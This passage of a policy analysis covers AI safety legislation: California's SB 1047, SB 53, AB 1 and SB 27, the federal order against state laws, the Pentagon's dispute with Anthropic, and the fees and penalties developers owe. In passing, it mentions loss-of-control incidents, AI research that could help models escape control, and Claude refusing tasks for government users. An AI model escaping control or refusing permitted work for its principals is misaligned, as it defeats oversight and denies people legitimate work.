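| Compliance certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance without the perjury clause | None |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept | Within 15 days, and mostly after death or injury |
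| Cluster operators check customers who could train a covered model | Kept | None |

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only large ones would give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to rest on better evidence of what AI systems could do.

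In his veto message, Newsom therefore made two of the critics' arguments, that such rules rest on too little knowledge and that they burden harmless uses. But his main objection was to selecting models by size, and SB 53 also selects them by computing power. Its revenue test takes even less account of how people use them. Newsom signed it anyway. It seems likely that a crude threshold bothered him less when crossing it meant publishing a document than when it meant a ban on release, though he may instead have changed his mind about thresholds.

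The new law, *California SB 53* (2025), addressed his objections mainly by requiring disclosure where SB 1047 would have required precautions. Its findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it does not make that care a general legal duty, as SB 1047 would have done.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that supports stricter rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". A bill that does a little is easier to agree on, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

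### What such laws have cost

There is little direct evidence about the cost of frontier safety laws. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and applies to a handful of companies, during an investment boom that would hide a modest loss. Economists have no similar developers that the law doesn't cover to compare them with. Most of the numbers in this debate therefore come from forecasts or from laws on other subjects.

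The best-known forecasts of compliance costs concern the EU's AI Act. In a 2021 study that the European Commission paid for, the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners listed the tasks the draft law required, estimated how many hours each would take, and multiplied by wages. For a high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the total came to about €29,000, or 17%. A company with no quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

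Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to estimate that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The centre belongs to a think tank that takes money from large technology companies. The original researchers objected that their 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the law's requirements. Even the lower estimate is a forecast about software for purposes such as hiring and lending, so it gives little idea of what a frontier developer will spend on a safety framework.

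The effects of privacy law on developers can be measured rather than forecast. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the lost apps had few users, and some presumably misused people's data. But nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so consumers probably lost some good ones too.

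Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

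These studies support the argument about fixed costs, but they examined a law that applied to millions of small businesses, and SB 53 exempts nearly all such businesses. Companies that keep products out of a strictly regulated market may be a closer comparison. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new AI model from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable, and its main difficulty seems to have been with privacy law. Europeans lost access to the model, but Meta kept developing it elsewhere.

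The EU itself has decided to delay the most burdensome part of the AI Act. Its Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into regulated products such as lifts get until August 2028. The Commission also wanted simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, and expected this to save them at least €225 million a year.

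Critics of regulation can fairly cite this delay as evidence. Legislators had set a deadline for compliance, but the technical standards on how to comply were not ready. However, the delay is stronger evidence against detailed procedures than against disclosure requirements, and the EU left in place the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### AB 1 and an evaluator in the building

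On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced bills that go well beyond SB 1047. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would:

- require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally, not just before release;
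- place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers;
- cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk;
- count loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026;
- let the state's emergency office issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

Most of these laws' provisions require developers to follow procedures, but an official could use an emergency order to stop a model's training or release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would first have had to persuade a court that the model had done harm or posed an imminent threat.

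The argument about small firms also gets stronger under AB 1, which would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, regardless of revenue. It would therefore reach start-ups that live on investors' money. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which gives a rough idea of what an embedded evaluator might cost. If each person cost $600,000 a year (an assumption), a permanent team of that size would cost $1.5 million a year, or 1.5% of the research budget of a company at the threshold and 0.15% of a budget of $1 billion. Even the smaller company could afford this. The loss of secrecy might matter more, because an evaluator who sees everything could later go to work for a competitor.

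The objection that officials know too little, however, is somewhat weaker if evaluators work inside the company. Officials know less than developers largely because they work elsewhere. An evaluator on site would learn about a new technique when the developer's staff did, and could judge whether it had made a precaution pointless.

### SB 27 and limits on research

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, falls in the last row of the table. It targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then build better ones. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

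One limit would cap the share of its computing power that a company may devote to frontier research. The other would let a company sell a new model to customers at once but make it wait before using that model to automate its own research. If the wait were three months, a model finished in June could write software for a bank that same week but could not help design its successor until September.

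Both limits apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said these were the five fastest-moving laboratories, and that the emergency office would review the limits every quarter. From July 2027 the office could also slow progress in other ways, or make companies use a minimum share of their computing power for safety.

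The argument from officials' ignorance is strongest on the size of the cap and the length of the wait, which the bill does not yet give. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for research and the state sets a cap of 40%. The company immediately loses a third of its research capacity. But if its total computing power doubles every year, the total will be one and a half times as large in about seven months, and 40% of that will equal the original research capacity. To slow the company for longer, officials would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need to know how much progress each percentage point of computing power produces, which nobody, including the company, knows with any confidence.

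The bill requires the office to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposes such limits, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. This should prevent careless decisions, but it doesn't help when the knowledge needed for a good decision doesn't exist.

The objection about harmless uses is also stronger against a cap on research. Such a cap would restrict work that makes a model better at finding tumours along with work that makes it better at escaping control, and often the same experiment does both. Companies could go on serving customers with existing products, but people who might have benefited from a better model would lose out if it arrived a year late, and they would never know it.

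SB 27 is less open to the other two objections. Its $1 billion threshold spares small firms, though those that depend on a large developer's next model would still be affected. A limit on computing power more clearly restricts conduct than speech, but the bill would also require monthly public reports, including surveys of employees, which are open to the objection about compelled statements. An order under AB 1 not to release a model would be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds.

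### Why some supporters now accept the cost

Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He doesn't say that this fear was mistaken. He thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and writes, "I no longer think we can afford to not take that risk." He has also given up on Congress acting in time.

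At the press conference for SB 27, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that basic safety practices exist but companies mostly don't follow them, because "companies are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If he is right, developers aren't using their superior knowledge, and the public gains less from deferring to their judgment than critics of safety laws suppose.

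Some people who would be subject to the limits agree. Mowshowitz lists an OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, as supporting both bills, and a Google DeepMind researcher, Neel Nanda, as hoping that Google will. Another commentator in his survey, who writes as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about using a fraction of computing power as the measure. Newsweek reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said publicly that governments must "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, though he was not endorsing either bill. Employees who speak for themselves don't commit their companies, and executives may find it easier to support a general call for limits than a specific percentage.

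Mowshowitz writes that the two bills carry out recommendations that even Newsom's administration made in a recent report, and in places go beyond them. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto the bills.

Unlike critics who fear that the limits would interfere too much, Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could escape them. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. A company could therefore run its research on small models, or let a start-up do the research and buy the results. Each developer would also choose how to measure its own computing power, and independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

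Their proposed remedies mostly require more interference. They want to remove or revise the exemption for small models, and they regret that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. Limits on development often have this problem, because a limit tight enough to be hard to avoid needs inspectors who can look into most of what a laboratory does. A separate bill in the package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists among its aims. A moratorium would avoid the need for a finely calibrated limit, but inspectors would still have to decide which research counted as self-improvement.

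Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might, very optimistically, allow about another year for safety research and agreements with other governments. The value of that year depends on how soon an AI outperforms the best human AI researchers. One of them gives even odds that this will happen by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, a cap that begins in April may come too late to help much. If such an AI is ten years away, California will be holding back useful research because of a distant danger, and officials will have to recognise this at a quarterly review and loosen the cap.

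## When government overrides safeguards set by companies or states

A government can also interfere by removing a safeguard. In December 2025 the White House set out to get rid of state AI laws it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model. In both cases federal officials substituted their own judgment about safety for that of a state or company. Critics who object to government interference as such should object to this too, or explain why they treat it differently.

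### The order against state laws

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints. Fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states force ideological bias into models; and some regulate beyond their own borders. The order gave federal agencies five main jobs:

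- The Attorney General would set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the "onerous" ones.
- States on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies would look for other grants to put at risk.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard to displace state ones.
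- The FTC would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Congress can displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption, but a president acting alone generally can't, as Bullock (2025) of the research group LawAI points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The AI executive order therefore relied on lawsuits, funding and agencies' existing powers. Bullock found problems with all three.

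The lawsuits were to argue, among other things, that state AI laws burden trade between states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California law on pork, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. The majority held that such laws generally stand unless they deliberately favour local businesses. Under an older test, from a 1970 case about cantaloupes, courts strike down a law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down New York's RAISE Act under that test, a judge would have to decide that the act does little for safety, and Bullock doubts that any federal court would overrule a legislature on such a question.

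The threat to broadband money was more serious. Of the $42.45 billion Congress provided for the broadband programme, the order targeted the part not needed for building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more. Nothing in the programme's statute seems to let officials withhold money over an unrelated AI law. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to make transport grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. Under the broadband statute, however, courts can overturn the agency's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, so a state might well lose. Even a state that expected to win might drop a bill rather than wait years for its money. Small rural states are the most vulnerable to this pressure, since they are less able than California or New York to afford the loss.

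As for the FCC, it regulates telecommunications, and AI isn't a telecommunications service.

The order has had modest results so far. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March. The FTC's statement was due the same day, but the agency released only a proposed version, in July. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department filed its views in August in support of Elon Musk's xAI in the company's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people.

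Illinois enacted its safety law seven months after the order, so the threats didn't deter legislators there. They may have deterred others, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

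### Colorado's law

The only state law criticised by name in the order was Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophes. It required companies to take reasonable care that certain AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, did not discriminate unlawfully. It also imposed many record-keeping duties. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but came to dislike it so much that he supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

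The White House said Colorado's act might force models to give false results. Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, and repayment rates differ between two groups. Adjusting the predictions to close the gap would make them less accurate. Bullock, who thinks the law was bad, answers that it covered only "unlawful" discrimination, so it would have required such an adjustment only if another law already did. A bank that explained the adjustment to its customers also wouldn't be deceiving them.

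The FTC sided with the White House. In its proposed statement, it warned that companies that "alter or steer" their models' answers to comply with laws like Colorado's risked deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could then face action from a state for not adjusting its model and from the FTC for adjusting it. In its order, the White House had objected to conflicting rules, but this conflict would have been worse than any between state laws.

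Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its act by then. Federal pressure may have helped, but the law was unpopular and the state's own governor wanted to be rid of it, so it might have been repealed anyway. The leaked draft of the order also contained passages attacking California's SB 53 and mocking the "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, but the White House cut both before Trump signed it. Colorado's experience is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to the frontier safety laws.

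### One national rule or none

The case for preemption doesn't depend on this order, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer sells the same model in every state and can't sensibly build fifty versions.
2. If the states' rules differ, it has to follow the strictest one everywhere.
3. The strictest state then governs the whole country, although its legislators answer only to its own voters.
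4. Congress should therefore set a single rule.

The case for national preemption grows stronger as state laws become stricter. The argument that differing state laws burden developers is weak against the three existing safety laws, because a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and most start-ups are exempt. The argument that one state's law affects people in other states is stronger against a bill like SB 27, because if California capped the leading developers' research computing, new models would arrive later in Texas too.

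Rules can be uniform without protecting anyone, just as a country with no smoke-alarm law treats every house the same. If Congress forbids state rules and puts nothing in their place, companies get a single national market and the public loses whatever protection the states provided. This is a good objection to the order, which attacked state laws immediately but left the federal replacement for later.

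It applies less clearly to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Illinois audits will take place once a year, so on this point the draft would give the public more protection than it removed.

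Unions and consumer advocates still opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is a long time to stop states from correcting a federal mistake. California's legislators took less than a year to decide that SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow, and under preemption they could not have broadened it.

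On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress could also set minimum standards and let states adopt stricter ones, as it does with the minimum wage. This would protect people in states that never pass a law, but it wouldn't satisfy companies that want one rule, since California could still impose stricter requirements.

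### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

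Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March.

The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, and that soldiers need to know their tools will work. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and could add others that nobody would notice. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in support of the government that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology can be dangerous even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

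Some evidence supported this worry. Claude had refused tasks for government users, and during a military operation overseas an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the model's use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's permission.

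Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the military is running it. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance laws didn't account for what AI can do with data about Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

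That offer matters because a customer who dislikes a seller's terms and goes elsewhere isn't interfering with anyone. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. But it also used legal powers no ordinary customer has, and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies' business.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

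| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence of a risk | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Required in advance | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

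The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Congress wrote the law in the California case to address hostile suppliers, such as one that hides malicious code in a military system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, so it more easily fits an American company with strong opinions. Each court may be right about its own statute, but their conclusions about why Hegseth acted contradict each other.

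Lin had the more detailed evidence on that question. The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the intelligence under-secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. In the memo he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

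The government's lawyers told Lin that they feared a secretly altered model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, which weakens any argument that the danger came from Anthropic's terms. It is also hard to see why Michael still wanted a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only basis for its claim of danger.

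Two of the three appeals judges gave more weight to uncertainty. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for an army to be careful with any language model, but a weaker reason to exclude one supplier and keep its rivals. The third judge, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

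Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic fared worst in court, where the government admitted to Lin that no statute allowed it. The government's lawyers said the narrower designation in her case would leave military contractors free to use Claude for other customers, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Before Lin blocked the measures in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about them. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

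On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for other suppliers in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. For now, both the D.C. Circuit's ruling and Lin's ruling on the other statute stand.

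### A test that doesn't depend on who intervenes

The two cases depended on much the same questions. Did officials have the legal power to act? Was their stated purpose the real one, and did they have evidence for it? Could they have achieved it by milder means? Could the other side appeal to someone independent before the damage was done? These questions also apply to safety laws.

| | Order against state laws | Measures against Anthropic | California's SB 53 |
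|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Doubtful for the broadband threat and FCC preemption | One designation upheld, one struck down; none for the business ban | Ordinary state legislation |
| Stated purpose | A single national market | Military security; one court found it a pretext | Less catastrophic risk and more public knowledge |
| Evidence | Little on what state laws cost | Thin on sabotage, better on unreliability | Good on secrecy, thin on how much risk the law removes |
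| Proportion | Poor where states lose money for unrelated projects | Poor, since the Pentagon could have changed supplier | Good, because the duties are light |
| Appeal | Possible, but slow and perhaps hopeless over broadband | Available, but only afterwards | The state must go to court to collect a penalty |

SB 53 does best, partly because it requires so little. A stricter state law would need better evidence. A federal preemption law could do better than the order because Congress clearly has the power to pass one, and it might also be proportionate if it included serious audits.

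Who intervenes matters for the first question, because the federal government has a better claim to run the armed forces and California's government has a better claim to protect Californians. It shouldn't matter for the others. Someone who calls a 15-day incident report meddling can't easily defend taking away a state's broadband money because the state asked for such a report. Whether a government is adding or removing a safeguard also matters less than it may seem. Removing a safeguard can lead to deaths, but so can a safeguard that makes a weapon fail when soldiers need it.

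An emergency order under California's AB 1 might have to take effect before a judge had seen it. The federal statute that the D.C. Circuit applied also lets an official act first and give notice later if the need is urgent. Supporters of safety laws who think Hegseth abused that power should want AB 1 to require written reasons, evidence specific to the model and a hearing within days, even if they trust the officials who would use it first.

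## Fees, fines and taxes: what developers pay under safety laws

Governments can make developers pay as well as give them orders. Some critics call the fees and fines in safety laws a tax.

To tell whether a payment is a tax, one can ask what makes a company owe it, what limits the amount and where the money goes.

| | Regulatory fee | Civil penalty | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a company owe it | Being in a regulated business, or applying for a permit | Breaking a rule | Having income, sales or property of a kind the legislature has chosen |
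| What limits it | The cost of regulating | A maximum in the law, and usually the seriousness of the breach | Whatever legislators vote for |
| Where the money goes | The regulator's expenses | Usually the government's general funds | General public spending |

Whether a payment is a tax or a fine depends on why a company owes it, not on its size. In 2019 France began charging large internet companies 3% of their French revenue from services such as online advertising. This is a tax, because a company owes it for doing business in France even if it breaks no rules. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, but a developer can avoid the fine by following the Act.

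### How courts tell a fee from a tax

In California, whether a charge is a fee or a tax can decide whether the law imposing it is valid. The state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house to raise a tax, while most other bills need only a majority. A company can therefore challenge a fee in court by arguing that it is a tax that legislators passed with too few votes.

The leading case is *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1997). California charged companies that made or sold products containing lead, and used the money to screen and treat children at risk of lead poisoning. The California Supreme Court held that the charge could be a regulatory fee, even though it paid for repairing harm and not just for inspecting the companies.

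Voters tightened the test in 2010 by passing Proposition 26, which treats any payment the state imposes as a tax unless it fits a listed exception. The exceptions include fines for breaking the law and charges for the reasonable cost of licences, investigations, inspections and audits. The state has to prove that a fee is no higher than necessary, and that each company's share fairly reflects the work it causes or the benefit it receives. A simple majority of California's legislature could therefore probably charge developers for inspecting their models, but a charge to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to AI would almost certainly need a two-thirds vote.

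New York's courts also compare a fee with the cost of the regulator's work, but they do so because only the legislature can create a tax. An agency that charges more than its work costs is taxing people without permission. In *Jewish Reconstructionist Synagogue v. Village of Roslyn Harbor* (1976), a village wanted a synagogue to pay whatever the zoning board spent on its application. The state's highest court held that fees must be reasonably necessary to the regulation and based on reliable evidence of what such work usually costs. New York has no two-thirds rule, so its legislature could replace an excessive fee with an explicit tax by an ordinary majority.

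### The fee California dropped

California's vetoed SB 1047 at one stage included fees. Under the July 2024 text, a new Frontier Model Division could "levy fees", including one for filing the yearly compliance certificate. The fees could not exceed the reasonable costs of administering the section of law that created the division. Under earlier wording, the division had to charge enough to cover its costs, and the July amendments appear to have changed that amount from a target to a limit.

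Developers' fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, which the division could have spent only on its own work and only after legislators approved the spending. CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the same bill, was in a separate section, so the fees could not have paid for it.

This was nearly a textbook regulatory fee, but some of the division's work had little to do with the companies paying for it. For example, the division had to draft model jury instructions. It also had to advise legislators on tax credits for developers of open models that the bill did not cover, so a large developer would have paid for advice on how to subsidise its smaller competitors. The developer could reasonably have argued that this part of the charge was a tax under Proposition 26.

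The bill's official summary listed it as needing only a majority, which suggests that the legislature's lawyers did not consider the fee a tax. Wiener's August amendments removed the fee, along with the division that would have charged it, before the Assembly passed the final bill. Had the fee remained, a successful challenge would have been a problem, because a tax needed 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes and the bill received fewer than 50. SB 53 contains no fee either, so California's taxpayers bear the cost of overseeing developers.

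### New York's levy

New York, like Illinois, chose to charge the companies. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" for "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act.

The levy extends a system that New York's Department of Financial Services already uses to charge banks and insurers for supervising them. In 2023 the department adopted a rule for charging virtual-currency companies too. An office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) will administer the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

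A developer that doesn't pay can't operate in the state, and after a hearing the office can also demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reads this as recovery of the unpaid bill, but the wording might also support an additional penalty that doubles the amount due. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to a missing or false ownership statement. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the attorney general could also sue for a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to file the statement.

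The act limits the total to the cost of oversight, but it doesn't cap that cost in dollars or require it to be "reasonable", as SB 1047 did. It also requires the total to be divided "pro rata", meaning in proportion, but doesn't specify whether the proportion depends on revenue, computing power, the number of models or something else.

How much developers will pay is also uncertain. Kaitlin Asrow, then the department's acting head, described the planned office to legislators in February 2026 without giving a cost (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The office seems to have started small. In September the governor announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

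The department's overall budget allows a rough estimate. PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by a union of state employees, puts the governor's proposal for that year at 1,441 posts and $471 million, or about $327,000 a post. Only $227 million was for staff pay, so the levy's "indirect costs" could easily exceed the salaries of the people who oversee AI.

At that rate, an office of 20 people would cost about $6.5 million a year. This example assumes that staff size, and that six large developers with $500 billion in combined revenue share the bill. The six include Anthropic, which reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, and a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold.

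| How New York divides the bill | Anthropic's share | Share of a developer with $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $1.1 million, or 8 minutes of revenue | $1.1 million, or 19 hours of revenue |
| By revenue | $890,000, or 7 minutes of revenue | $6,500, or 7 minutes of revenue |

The choice of method hardly matters to Anthropic. The smaller company would pay more than 160 times as much under equal shares, so the method matters far more to it than whether the office employs 20 people or 40. Equal shares would also create a jump at the threshold: a developer with $499 million in revenue would pay nothing, while one with $501 million would pay $1.1 million. That is about 0.2% of the company's revenue and unlikely to ruin it. The company might well spend more preparing the documents that the office reads.

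### The European fee on platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the Commission already supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them for the cost. The first annual charges totalled about €45 million. The Commission divides the total mainly by number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income (its profit after costs and taxes).

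The cap protects companies from very large fees, but it also means that a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs, and profitable platforms have to cover its share. Meta complained about this when it challenged its fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok on a narrower ground, that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

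A cap based on profit would work poorly for AI developers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite $17 billion in revenue. Under the European formula, it might pay nothing while Google, which is very profitable, paid part of Anthropic's share. New York could avoid this by dividing its levy among developers according to revenue. Publishing the method in a formal rule before sending the first bills would also be wise, since Meta and TikTok won their cases over how the Commission had adopted its method, not over whether it could charge them.

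### How much a breach can cost

Penalties vary much more than fees. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final act allows $1 million and $3 million.

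SB 1047 would have let a court impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. Because the bill set a $100 million threshold for training costs, the maximum penalties for most covered models would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The bill based the calculation on average market prices for cloud computing so that a company could not reduce its penalty by claiming it had paid less for its chips.

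Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows how long a company takes to earn the amount of each maximum fine. The European figure uses annual revenue estimated from the company's current rate.

| Maximum penalty | Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | Developer with $500 million a year |
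|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: $1 million | 8 minutes | 18 hours |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 23 minutes | 2 days |
| SB 1047, first violation, $100 million training run: $10 million | 78 minutes | 7 days |
| SB 1047, later violation, same run: $30 million | 4 hours | 22 days |
| EU, AI Act: 3% of worldwide revenue | 11 days | At least 11 days |

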